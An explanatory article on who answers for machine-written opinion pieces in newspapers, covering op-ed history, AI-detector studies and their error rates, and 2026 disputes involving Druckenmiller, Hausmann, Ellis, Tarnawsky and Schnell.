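# Editorial accountability for machine-written opinion in news organizations

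## What counts as machine-written opinion, and who normally answers for a newspaper's views?

On August 24, 2026, The Wall Street Journal printed an op-ed, a signed opinion article by someone outside the newspaper's staff, in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller told NOTUS, but he denied that AI had written the whole article (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). The Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended the op-ed as Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion."

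Machine-written opinion is published argument or commentary worded wholly or largely by a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). It has appeared under the names of real people, under invented names, and as the output of tools that publishers run themselves. Every form raises a question of editorial responsibility, which is the duty of an identified person or company to answer for what a newspaper publishes, whoever wrote it. Long before chatbots, newspapers assigned this responsibility according to the kind of article.

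### Kinds of opinion text

An editorial states the newspaper's own view, usually without a byline (the line that names the author). According to the textbook chapter *Opinion-Based Journalism*, an editorial board, made up mostly of section editors and managers, usually votes on a position. One member then writes the article, which runs unsigned so that readers take it as the outlet's view. In 2020 The Washington Post's *The Post's View* described editorials as the views of the Post "as an institution," settled by debate among the board. The Boston Globe keeps its newsroom out of the process, including when the board endorses candidates. At The Plainsman, a student newspaper, an editorial gives the majority opinion of the board and does not speak for staff outside it, as its editors explained in *The difference between a letter to the editor, a column and an editorial* (2022).

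An editorial gives readers a position that identifiable people agreed to publish and can defend if someone challenges it, rather than a report of one person's sincere belief. The editorial board member who drafts it may have voted the other way.

A staff columnist speaks for nobody else at the paper. Columns cover a wider range of subjects than editorials and need not argue for anything. A columnist may review films or describe a child's first week at college. Advice columnists reply to readers' personal problems. They are responsible for their advice, and the stakes are a little different because readers may act on it.

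Letters to the editor express only the views of the people who send them. Newspapers do little to check the opinions in them, but they do some checking of the senders. The New York Times asks for the writer's town and phone number (*Submit a Letter to The Editor*), and the Deseret News asks for a full name, contact details and place of residence (*Submit a letter to the editor or op-ed*).

That leaves the op-ed, where most of the trouble with AI has arisen. The New York Times, in *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, wants such an article to argue a case "in the author's voice," supported by facts and some expert knowledge or first-hand experience of the subject. "Op-ed" refers to the page opposite the editorial page, though many people think it means opposition to the paper's own view, and *Opinion-Based Journalism* comes close to that reading. Kathleen Kingsbury, the Times's opinion editor,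 corrected this misreading in *Why The New York Times Is Retiring the Term 'Op-Ed'* (2021), where she renamed the paper's op-eds "guest essays." Her section now publishes about two dozen of them a week, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026).

The Times introduced the modern op-ed page on September 21, 1970, and other papers soon copied it. *A Profitable Public Sphere* (Socolow, 2010) traces the idea to John B. Oakes, who later ran the Times's editorial page. In 1956 a friend in public relations sent Oakes a short article setting out the Suez Canal Company's case against Egypt's seizure of the canal. Oakes liked it but had nowhere to put it. It was too long for a letter and was neither a news story nor a magazine piece, he recalled in an oral history (Columbia University, *John B. Oakes*). The rival Herald Tribune printed it under the name of the company's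 chairman. Oakes later regarded this episode as the origin of the op-ed page, so the form began with an article that the person who signed it had not drafted.

Oakes thought diversity of opinion "the lifeblood of democracy" and wanted the page to bring in disagreement. The publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, announced that views contrary to the paper's editorials would be particularly welcome. Sulzberger also wanted revenue, so he reserved a quarter of the page for a premium advertisement. The page made a net profit of $112,000 in its first six months. Editors told contributors to aim for about 700 words and to be "highly individualistic, opinionated, and pungent," but they did not always get such writing. Within about a year David Schneiderman, a staff member on loan to the page, complained that it ran "so much junk by the famous" while better articles waited for months.

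### Who answered for what

Before AI, three parties were responsible for an op-ed. The signatory, the person named as author, answered for the argument. The section editor answered for choosing and checking the article, and the publisher answered for everything in the paper.

Newspapers ask contributors for information that matters only if someone will have to answer for the article later. The Washington Examiner (2026), for example, asks for proof of identity and disclosure of any conflicts of interest. Signatories never had to write every word themselves, and many officials and executives have relied on ghostwriters, who write text that someone else signs. But signatories did have to take responsibility for the result. Druckenmiller accepted that responsibility, saying, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

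The editor's share of the responsibility is easier to overlook. Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism, argues that readers roughly understand how a chief executive's op-ed gets written, so disclosing the real writer is less pressing than it would be elsewhere. But he holds that editors must know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the named author stands behind every word. The media critic Dan Kennedy, who quotes him in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, would also tell readers. At the Times, editors ask guest writers to give the people they criticize a chance to respond, and the opinion section has its own fact-checkers.

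In 2020, The New York Times published an op-ed in which Senator Tom Cotton called for troops to quell the protests over George Floyd's murder, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter against it. Nobody disputed that the argument was Cotton's. But James Bennet, who ran the opinion section, admitted that he had not read the article before publication, and he resigned within days.

The publisher is responsible for the whole paper, however the paper divides itself internally. Large American newspapers keep a "firewall" between news and opinion. The Journal's owner applies different standards to the two, a spokeswoman told Nover (2026) in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Outsiders may not respect that division. In 2022 the Times's opinion section released a video accusing the Taliban of revenge killings, and Afghan officials threatened to close the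 Kabul bureau, whose reporters had not seen the video before its release. Opinion editors explained that the newsroom had played no part in it, but CJR reports that the distinction meant nothing to the Taliban.

### The tools of accountability

The byline is the simplest tool for assigning responsibility. It lets readers consider who wrote a piece and tells anyone with a complaint whom to pursue, so misusing it angers people. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI failures for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the case of a Cleveland reporter who found her name on a news story that she said she had neither written nor reviewed. She had been on her honeymoon. The paper removed her name and added a note saying that the byline was an error.

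An editor's note is a notice that a publication adds to an article after it appears, to correct, explain or withdraw it. Editors don't have to write one. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a guest column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, stating that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the paper's code prohibits this. The Journal added nothing to Druckenmiller's article, even after he confirmed that he had used AI.

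A correction fixes a specific error in an article that stays published. The Times issued one in May 2026 after a reporter used an AI tool's summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation; the corrected story quotes a real speech. A retraction withdraws the whole article, and papers differ in how much record of it they keep. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit outlet that ran an AI-written column by an invented author in April 2026, kept the page online and replaced the text with a note that the column had not met its standards.

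People outside the newspaper have two further remedies. In some countries they can complain to a press council, a body that the industry usually sets up to judge complaints against its members. Its main sanction is to make the paper publish the ruling. The United States has had no national council since the 1980s. Anyone defamed by an article can also sue, and the label "opinion" gives less protection than many writers suppose. The textbook chapter *Writing Opinions* contrasts two statements a student might write. "I find my teacher tedious" describes a feeling, which nobody can prove false. "In my opinion, my teacher doesn't prepare for class" is a claim about what the teacher does, and it may be libel if it is untrue.

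All of these depend on having someone who can respond. An editor cannot write an honest note about how an article was produced without someone to ask, and if the author does not exist, only the newspaper can answer a complaint against them.

### How a language model argues for any side

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. To write an essay, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, about a thousand times for an op-ed. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing, which includes arguments for and against nearly every position, and then train it further to follow instructions.

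A language model can write an opinion article without anyone having made up their mind about the subject. If someone asks for 700 words against the Treasury's bond purchases, the request becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the likely continuations are sentences that such an article would contain. If the request says "in favor of" instead, different sentences become likely. Current models often plan the article or look up facts first, which improves the article, but these steps don't require anyone to have an opinion about the purchases either.

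This is why the existence of a fluent argument is no evidence that anyone believes it. An essay supports the idea that its author holds a view only to the extent that a believer is more likely to produce it than a non-believer. If a model returns a competent essay for either side 99 times in 100, whatever the person at the keyboard thinks, the ratio of those two chances is 99 to 99. The essay leaves the odds exactly where they were. (In practice the match is imperfect, since developers train models to decline some requests and a model may argue one side better than the other. But that reflects the model's training and reveals nothing about the person who asked.)

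Human writers can also argue whatever position they are asked to, as lawyers and speechwriters do for a living. But writing 700 words took an afternoon, and few people spent that long defending a position they rejected unless someone paid them. The effort was a weak sign that the writer believed the argument and had thought about it. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, made a similar point when he told NOTUS that the use of AI raises doubts about "how much time and thought actually went into the piece."

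Evidence that a contributor believes a machine-written op-ed has to come from outside the text. Gigot's defence relied on the Journal having known Druckenmiller for many years, not on anything in his prose. That approach is sensible, but it works only for contributors the editor already knows, and Oakes's page was meant to have room for strangers.

### Degrees of AI involvement

A writer who "used AI" may have used it a little or a lot. The lightest use is research, such as finding sources or testing an idea before writing. The Deseret News calls AI a helpful tool for research and brainstorming. Education Week, in its *Opinion Submission Guidelines*, asks writers to disclose even this use in advance.

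Proofreading comes next, and it soon turns into rewriting. Jo Tarnawsky, a contributor to the Australian site Crikey, said that she had used ChatGPT to check spelling and sense, to suggest subheadings and "in some cases, ask for better phrasings." Crikey, which bans AI, took down four of her articles. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, told Semafor for its article *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that an essay he wrote for The Washington Post rested on his own thinking. He said he had used ChatGPT to check grammar and to "refine a few arguments," which goes beyond proofreading.

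In condensing, the writer supplies a full draft and the model shortens it, as with Hausmann's column. The shortened version may keep all of the writer's claims but few of the original sentences. In drafting from notes, the model writes first and the person revises. Cath Ellis, a professor at Western Sydney University, wrote down some thoughts and had an AI assistant turn them into the structure of an article. Her university said that she had also uploaded 40,000 words of her own material. Ellis maintained that the article was written "with" AI and not "by" it, but The Sydney Morning Herald removed it.

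At the far end, a person names a topic and perhaps a side, and the model supplies the reasons as well as the words.

Cases differ both in who chose the words and in who supplied the argument, so they don't fit on a single scale from innocent to guilty. By her university's account, Ellis's article expressed ideas she had developed over more than a decade, in wording that first came from a machine. Someone else might take a whole argument from a chatbot and write it up in their own words. The result would not count as machine-written opinion, which is defined by wording, and an AI detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) would have little to find. Yet the signatory would have contributed less thought than Ellis did. Newspapers disagree about which of the two matters. Gigot asked whether an article reflects the author's "original argument." The Times tells freelancers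 to submit nothing that AI tools have "generated, modified or enhanced," according to an email that Futurism reporter Harrison Dupré reviewed. That rule applies to the wording, regardless of who thought of the argument.

### Three situations

The documented cases fall into three groups, according to who speaks.

In some cases, a real person signs the piece. Druckenmiller, Hausmann and Ellis could each say what they had done and whether they meant what they signed. The signatory, editor and publisher keep their usual roles, and the dispute is over how much of the work a person still vouches for by signing it.

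In other cases, the byline belongs to an invented person. The Irish Times' *A message from the Editor* describes a column about Irish women and fake tan by someone purporting to be a young immigrant. Over several days, the supposed author accepted edits, offered personal anecdotes and sent links to research. The paper removed the column within about a day of publishing it, and the editor, Ruadhán Mac Cormaic, apologized for a hoax that appeared to involve AI-generated text and an AI-generated photograph. Someone had certainly corresponded with the paper, but readers had no identifiable person to hold accountable for the argument, so the editor had to answer for it.

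Sometimes a publisher uses its own tool to write opinion pieces. The company has chosen the system and published its output, perhaps under a collective name such as "Editorial Team" or no name at all. No outside contributor has deceived anyone, and no individual has signed the piece. If no editor reads each text before it appears, the publisher is the only one of the three parties left to answer for it.

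## How much published opinion is written by machines?

Contributors rarely disclose that a language model wrote their op-ed, so estimates of how often it happens depend on AI detectors. The three main counts of newspaper opinion all use Pangram, a commercial detector. An article is "flagged" if a detector classifies it as containing AI-written text. A flag is evidence of machine writing but not proof, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the detector is wrong.

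### Three national newspapers, 2022 to 2025

The largest count comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 44,803 opinion pieces through Pangram, all published between August 2022 and September 2025: 16,964 from The Wall Street Journal, 15,977 from The Washington Post and 11,862 from The New York Times. They also compared opinion with news at the same three papers during the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged these shares:

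| Newspaper | Opinion, 2022 | Opinion, 2025 | Opinion, June–Sept. 2025 | News, June–Sept. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| The Washington Post | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.56% | 0.71% |

Across the papers combined, opinion was 6.4 times as likely as news to contain flagged text, but the ratio was about 10 at the Post and only 1.6 at the Times. By subject, opinion pieces on science and technology had the highest rate in 2025, at 9.0%.

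Most of the flagged articles appeared to be only partly machine-written. Pangram labels each text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, and 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces from that summer were mixed. Of the 3,420 opinion pieces in these papers, about 135 were labeled mixed and 21 AI-generated, so only about 0.6% looked machine-written from start to finish.

Most of the 219 authors whose work was flagged wrote for the papers only occasionally. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates of flagged work, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues suggest this is because guest writers lack the editing and newsroom support that staff writers have. A simpler explanation may be that the guests' ghostwriters now use chatbots.

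Smaller papers could well publish more machine-written opinion than these three. The same study covered 186,507 articles of all kinds from 1,528 American newspapers, and Pangram flagged 9.1% of them. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The median small paper had a rate of only about 3%, so a minority of small papers with high rates accounts for much of that gap.

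Two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram. Spero is its cofounder and chief executive, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The company benefits if people believe that AI writing is spreading and that its product can detect it, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The archive itself supplies one. Hardly anyone could have used a language model to write an op-ed before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so a flag on an older article is almost certainly a mistake. Pangram flagged 5 of the 4,344 opinion pieces from 2022, or 0.12%, and most of those pieces appeared before ChatGPT did. At the same error rate, about four of the roughly 156 flags from the summer of 2025 would be false. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, most of the increase would remain. (The check cannot rule out that people who read a lot of chatbot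 prose have begun to write like it, which would produce more false flags now than in 2022.)

### How a detector classifies a text

Early detectors ran an article through a language model to measure how probable each word was. Machine-written text tends to consist of likely words, so these detectors flag text with low perplexity, which is roughly a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

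Pangram and its competitor GPTZero are classifiers, meaning neural networks trained on many examples of human and machine writing. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matched machine-written ones, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). With matched pairs, the network has to pick up differences in the writing. If all the machine-written examples were about marketing and all the human ones about fishing, it could score perfectly by recognizing the subject.

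Pangram divides an article into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the estimates into an overall score and a label. It labels an article "mixed" if some segments look human-written and others look machine-written.

The "mixed" label doesn't show how much of an article a model wrote, which is what an editor would most want to know. A columnist might write a full draft and ask a chatbot to smooth a few paragraphs, or give the chatbot an outline and then rewrite the opening. Both articles could be labeled mixed, although a model wrote most of only the second. In the newspaper study, Russell and colleagues also counted Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" results as mixed, so some of these articles may reflect the detector's uncertainty rather than a combination of human and machine writing.

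*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) explains that later versions of Pangram label text as AI-assisted only once the amount of AI editing passes a threshold. If a writer just has a chatbot fix the commas, the text should normally be labeled as human.

An AI detector produces a label and a score, which nobody can check against a source, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, produces the passage that someone copied, so anyone can compare the two texts.

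### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Russell and colleagues cite Pangram's own figure of 0.001% for news articles, and a company spokesperson gave Semafor a figure of 0.01%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists the company's claim of near-zero false positives among vendors' marketing claims and says it applies to the label for fully AI-generated text.

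The 0.12% rate for the 2022 opinion pieces is low, though it is more than a hundred times the company's rate for news. Part of the difference may come from counting mixed results as flags. Russell and colleagues also cite a 2025 test by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, who had no part in the newspaper study and also found a low rate.

Other researchers have since tried Pangram on their own material. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) ran 200 human-written texts through both Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. But a sample of 200 is too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human-written texts would still flag none of 200 about one time in 20.

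A better test comes from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, about half of them from before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly labeled 0.3% of the earlier applicants "AI", and GPTZero wrongly labeled 0.8% at high confidence. Each applicant submitted several essays and a flag on any one counted, so the rates per essay are lower. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers counted "mixed" results as AI use. GPTZero gave the researchers free access but, as far as they report, had no say in the results.

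This matters for newspapers because most flags on opinion pieces are mixed results. Pangram flagged only five of the 2022 pieces, which is reassuring because that check counted mixed results too. But the check used an older version of Pangram on three heavily edited newspapers, and the rate may not carry over to a student paper or a newer version.

Detectors also disagree. Russell and colleagues gave GPTZero 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled human-written and 500 that it had labeled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human-written ones but only 392 of the AI-generated ones. Pangram rarely flags older articles, so most of the other 108 are probably machine-written articles that GPTZero missed. Still, an editor using GPTZero would have cleared about a fifth of the articles that an editor using Pangram would have questioned. The comparison left out articles that Pangram had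 labeled mixed, where disagreement is likely to be greater.

AI texts that detectors miss are harder to count than false flags, because researchers have no archive of op-eds known to be machine-written. Developers tune commercial detectors to avoid false accusations, so some AI text gets through. Companies also sell "humanizers," programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. Any count of flagged articles will therefore leave out some of the articles whose writers tried hardest to hide their use of AI.

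*Frontier models need only one text* found that the best general-purpose language models now match dedicated detectors at identifying machine-written text. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with one such model, compared with $376 with Pangram, a dedicated detector.

### Guest essays in August 2026

After the dispute over Druckenmiller's op-ed, Semafor did its own count by running a month of guest submissions to the same three newspapers, 310 articles in all, through Pangram. Pangram classified ten as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. The Times had published 12 of these 50 and the Post 17, which leaves 21 for the Journal.

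Semafor's figure of 50 out of 310, or 16%, does not show that AI use has more than tripled since the summer of 2025, when the figure was 4.56%. Semafor counted only guest essays, while the earlier study counted all opinion pieces, including those by staff columnists, which are almost never flagged. Suppose that guests wrote 30% of the opinion pieces in 2025 and accounted for all the flags. Then 4.56% of all opinion pieces would have been 15% of guest essays, and almost all of the apparent increase would disappear. The real proportion of guests may be quite different, but this example shows how much of the gap the choice of articles could explain.

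Semafor also used a later version of Pangram, which has different thresholds for classifying text as human, mixed or AI. To find out whether guests' use of AI has risen since 2025, someone would have to run guest essays from both years through the same version.

### What a flag means for one writer

Suppose people had written all 310 of those guest essays without AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be expected to flag 310 × 0.001 = 0.31 of them, so in most months it would flag none. With a rate of 5%, the expected number is 310 × 0.05 = 15.5, and an editor who relied on it could expect to accuse innocent writers every month.

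Now take the 50 flags that Semafor actually found, and assume for simplicity that the detector catches every text containing AI writing. If *N* is the number of such texts and *f* the false positive rate, then

*N* + *f* × (310 − *N*) = 50.

With *f* at 0.1%, *N* is 49.7 and the expected number of false flags is about 0.26, so a flagged writer has roughly a 1 in 190 chance of having used no AI. With *f* at 5%, *N* falls to about 36 and 13 or 14 of the 50 flags are false, so more than a quarter of the flagged writers would have used no AI.

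Most of the flags are correct even at 5%, so the result is still useful as an industry-wide count at either rate. The difference between the two rates matters a great deal, though, to an editor deciding whether to withdraw a particular person's article. None of the tests above found a rate near 5% for Pangram's "AI" label. But Pangram rated 40 of Semafor's 50 articles as only partly AI-written, and Isley and colleagues found it much less reliable on results of that kind.

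The odds that a flag is correct also depend on how common AI writing is among the people being checked. The five flags on the 2022 pieces were probably all false because those pieces contained little or no AI writing, though the detector was no less accurate on them than on recent articles.

Writers accused of using AI can defend themselves better with their older work than with the detector's average error rate. If a writer's natural style triggers the detector, it should flag that older work as well, though new writers have no such archive. Russell and colleagues ran this test on ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles. The detector, Pangram, flagged almost none of what the ten had published before ChatGPT, but 40.4% of their work from 2025.

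### Writers whose first language is not English

A detector with a low average error rate can still do much worse on some groups of writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). At least one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, a figure also given in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

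The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard the words are to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. Liang's group tested this with ChatGPT. False flags fell sharply when it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the eighth-graders' essays, so students could make their own writing look more human by having a chatbot enrich its vocabulary.

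One contributor flagged in Semafor's count, who is from Venezuela, raised this bias as an objection. The concern is fair to raise about any detector, but the 2023 study predates Pangram and provides little direct evidence about it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* recounts that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied to the study that its own product showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. Op-eds are usually more than twice that length.

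In the admissions study, which is newer, Isley and colleagues mainly used GPTZero and found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken the TOEFL or a similar exam. They also found that international applicants used AI far more. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of them, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. If a detector flags a newspaper's foreign contributors more often, that alone doesn't show the detector is biased, because those contributors may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

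However, applicants to an American graduate school write better English than many people, and other detectors still fail badly. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero, on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The worst detectors were the older kind, which measure how predictable each word is.

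They also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version, for a total of 135,389 pairs. Some detectors gave the edited version a higher AI score and others a lower one, although the author and the content were the same. Newspapers edit nearly everything they print, so with detectors like these, a contributor's score could depend partly on the copy editor.

For autistic writers, the evidence of bias is so far only anecdotal.

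### Politicians' op-eds, and who discloses AI use

New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) also asked the writers what they had done, which detector flags alone can't establish. Its reporters collected 54 op-eds by elected officials that had appeared since May 1 in City & State, the Albany Times Union and the New York Daily News. Pangram flagged AI-written text in 28 of them and classified the other 26 as fully human. The reporters then contacted the officials behind the flagged articles. Nine acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in a total of 10 articles. Four denied it, five said they could not be sure, and nine did not reply.

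That confirms at least 10 of the 28 flags, and neither of the larger counts has this kind of evidence. However, it supports only the claim that someone used AI. Most of the officials described the use as limited, and none admitted to having a model generate an entire piece. In one case, Pangram had flagged a single paragraph of an op-ed on data centers. The senator's office said that one of several outside contributors had used AI and that the office itself had not.

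The reporters contacted only officials whose articles Pangram had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the 26 op-eds it labeled human also had help from a chatbot. The rate of one in two shouldn't be applied to guest contributors in general, because politicians have staff who write for them and were already among the heaviest users of chatbots in the national papers.

Editors had mostly not noticed. The Times Union's opinion editor told New York Focus that she had not suspected one of the acknowledged op-eds because the first draft had punctuation errors and the style matched four earlier pieces by the same mayor. Admissions officers did somewhat better in the experiment by Isley and colleagues. Given one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written and one it classified as human, they would rate the first as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

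Newspapers rarely tell readers when an article is AI-generated. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in five. All five were environmental reports such as weather forecasts and air quality alerts. The researchers could find no public AI policy for 91 of the 100 newspapers. The sample consisted of news articles, so it doesn't show how often op-eds carry a disclosure, which would have to start with the contributor.

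None of the 54 New York op-eds disclosed any use of AI when they were published, although City & State added notices to five of them after the reporters asked questions. Five officials behind other op-eds said they could not tell whether AI was involved because too many people had worked on the text, so they could not have written an accurate notice even if they had been willing.

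## What happened when real contributors signed machine-written text?

In five disputes from 2026, the person who signed an opinion article or the newspaper confirmed that AI had helped produce it. These cases don't depend on AI detectors, so they show what editors do once they know AI was used. In a sixth dispute, the writer denies using AI, and nobody has established otherwise.

### Stanley Druckenmiller, The Wall Street Journal

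Druckenmiller's op-ed, "Let the Bond Market Speak," called the Treasury's plan to buy back bonds a mistake. He had worked with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, under the investor George Soros and is sometimes called Bessent's mentor, so the criticism was newsworthy in itself.

Readers soon suspected that a chatbot had written Druckenmiller's piece. They picked out sentences such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management" and posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which classified the whole text as AI-generated. When a reporter from NOTUS asked him about it, Druckenmiller replied that he writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems." He said he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions and did not see why any of this was relevant.

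The Journal held that he had broken no policy. The paper has published no AI guidelines for contributors, according to Tobitt, who keeps Press Gazette's list of AI failures. Its public page on AI describes the work of the newsroom, which is separate from the opinion section. Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, took the paper's response as permission for opinion contributors to use AI without disclosing it.

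Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor, then defended the decision in a column. According to a summary by the Greek news outlet To Vima, he holds his staff to a stricter standard than his guests. Staff columns and editorials must be entirely original, with no AI drafting, because readers should be able to trust that both the ideas and the prose are the writer's. Most guests are not professional writers, and he wants them for their expertise and standing, so he asks only that the argument be their own. NextDraft's *By and Byline* quotes him comparing AI with the speechwriters whom politicians and chief executives already employ, and mocking "media pharisees."

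Gigot also doubted that disclosure would work, since editors might have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. That would be tedious, though NOTUS got a usable answer with one question. (It helped that Druckenmiller wasn't embarrassed. In Gigot's view, the investor's real offense was admitting it.)

The op-ed stayed up without a label. LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, published in the media newsletter Status, that some of the Journal's newsroom staff and its union raised concerns about the precedent. Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors."

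People outside the Journal disagreed about the piece. The technology investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" to publish such a piece without telling readers in the first sentence, according to Nover. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, agreed with Gigot that AI is part of life but thought the Journal should at least have disclosed its use. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, thought that in the long run only the quality of the writing would matter. Many people in finance were amused or impressed. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* quotes the economist Claudia Sahm, who called the use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't even spent his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

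### Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times

Earlier the same month, the Financial Times had taken a very different view of what looks like a smaller use of AI. Hausmann, director of Harvard's Growth Lab, had written a guest column on President Trump's tariffs. Readers questioned whether AI had written it, and Pangram rated it a mixture of human and machine writing, 79% AI.

The FT disclosed in a note at the top of the column that AI had condensed a longer draft, but the wording doesn't make clear who used the AI. The reports by Tobitt, NOTUS and Axios quote no explanation from Hausmann.

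Under the FT's code of conduct, the "default position" is that nobody may use generative AI to write an article or any part of its text. Exceptions need approval. The FT's note described the ban broadly, as covering "the writing process," and a model that condenses an article also determines most of the final wording. Still, whether shortening a draft counts as writing is a fair question, and an economist with a finished draft might well think the writing was over.

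The column remained online, and Tobitt records no sanction beyond the note, but the episode was still embarrassing. Michael Socolow, the University of Maine professor whose history of the op-ed page traced it to John Oakes, complained on X that it would be hard to teach students to write persuasively when "a star Econ professor" was publishing "AI slop" in the FT.

### Cath Ellis, The Sydney Morning Herald

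Ellis, who studies academic integrity and the effects of AI on universities, published an opinion article on that subject in the Herald in June 2026. The newspaper later listed what it regarded as signs of AI in the text: groups of three, unnecessary jargon, and pairs of short sentences that deny one thing and assert another.

Ellis said she had given an AI assistant some thoughts to arrange into an article. Her university described a larger role for the assistant, Microsoft's Copilot. It said Copilot provided prompts and summarized the 40,000 words of her own material that she had uploaded, and that this became the basis of the early drafts.

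Luke McIlveen, the Herald's executive editor, said that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication," and the paper took the article down. Neither the paper nor the contributor's employer, Western Sydney University, disputed the facts, but the university called her conduct "sophisticated and appropriate" and consistent with its own position on AI.

Ellis would probably have passed Gigot's test, because the argument was her own and the university calls her a global leader in the field. If she had sent the same text to the Journal, it might still be online.

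### Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey

The Australian site Crikey acted more severely than any of the others, although its case involved the lightest use of AI, if the writer's account is right. Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, was writing a series for the site. In March 2026, after an installment about using "ethical influence to create change," Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, said on LinkedIn that she should have declared that AI "wrote much of this article."

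Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, responded the next day. Tarnawsky had confirmed using ChatGPT, but only to check and polish the article, while Walsh had alleged much heavier use. Crikey did not need to decide who was right, because its guidelines prohibit AI altogether. It removed the article and three earlier articles in the series.

Black then conceded that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky a link to the guidelines before she submitted the article. Black said the site needed to be clearer with new contributors, including about limited uses of AI.

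The removal can still be defended, because a ban on AI is partly a promise to readers, and the piece broke that promise whether or not the contributor knew. But an editor's note like the FT's would also have informed readers of the breach, with less damage to a writer whom nobody had warned.

### Santiago Schnell, The Washington Post

Schnell was provost, or chief academic officer, of Dartmouth College when the Post published his guest column about AI cheating on August 9, 2026. He wanted degrees to show what a graduate can do without AI. Semafor found the column later that month during its count of guest essays, and Pangram classified all of it as AI-written.

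Schnell acknowledged using ChatGPT to refine and check the essay, and said the Post then edited it over several rounds. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software." Read literally, the rule excludes even grammar checkers, so the use Schnell described would break it, however minor. A spokesperson referred Semafor to the policy but would not comment on the flagged articles. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), an Associated Press report from late October, mentions no editor's note or retraction by the Post.

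The consequences came instead from Dartmouth's student newspaper, which ran nine of Schnell's other recent pieces, including two academic papers, through Pangram. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026) reported a median score of 96% AI-written for his 2026 work. Pangram classified his writing from before ChatGPT as human. Schnell told the newspaper by email that he used AI for things like copyediting and clarity, and that it was no substitute for his own judgment. The students ran that email through Pangram too, and it was flagged. Schnell then explained that he had drafted the email himself and used an AI tool to help with the language.

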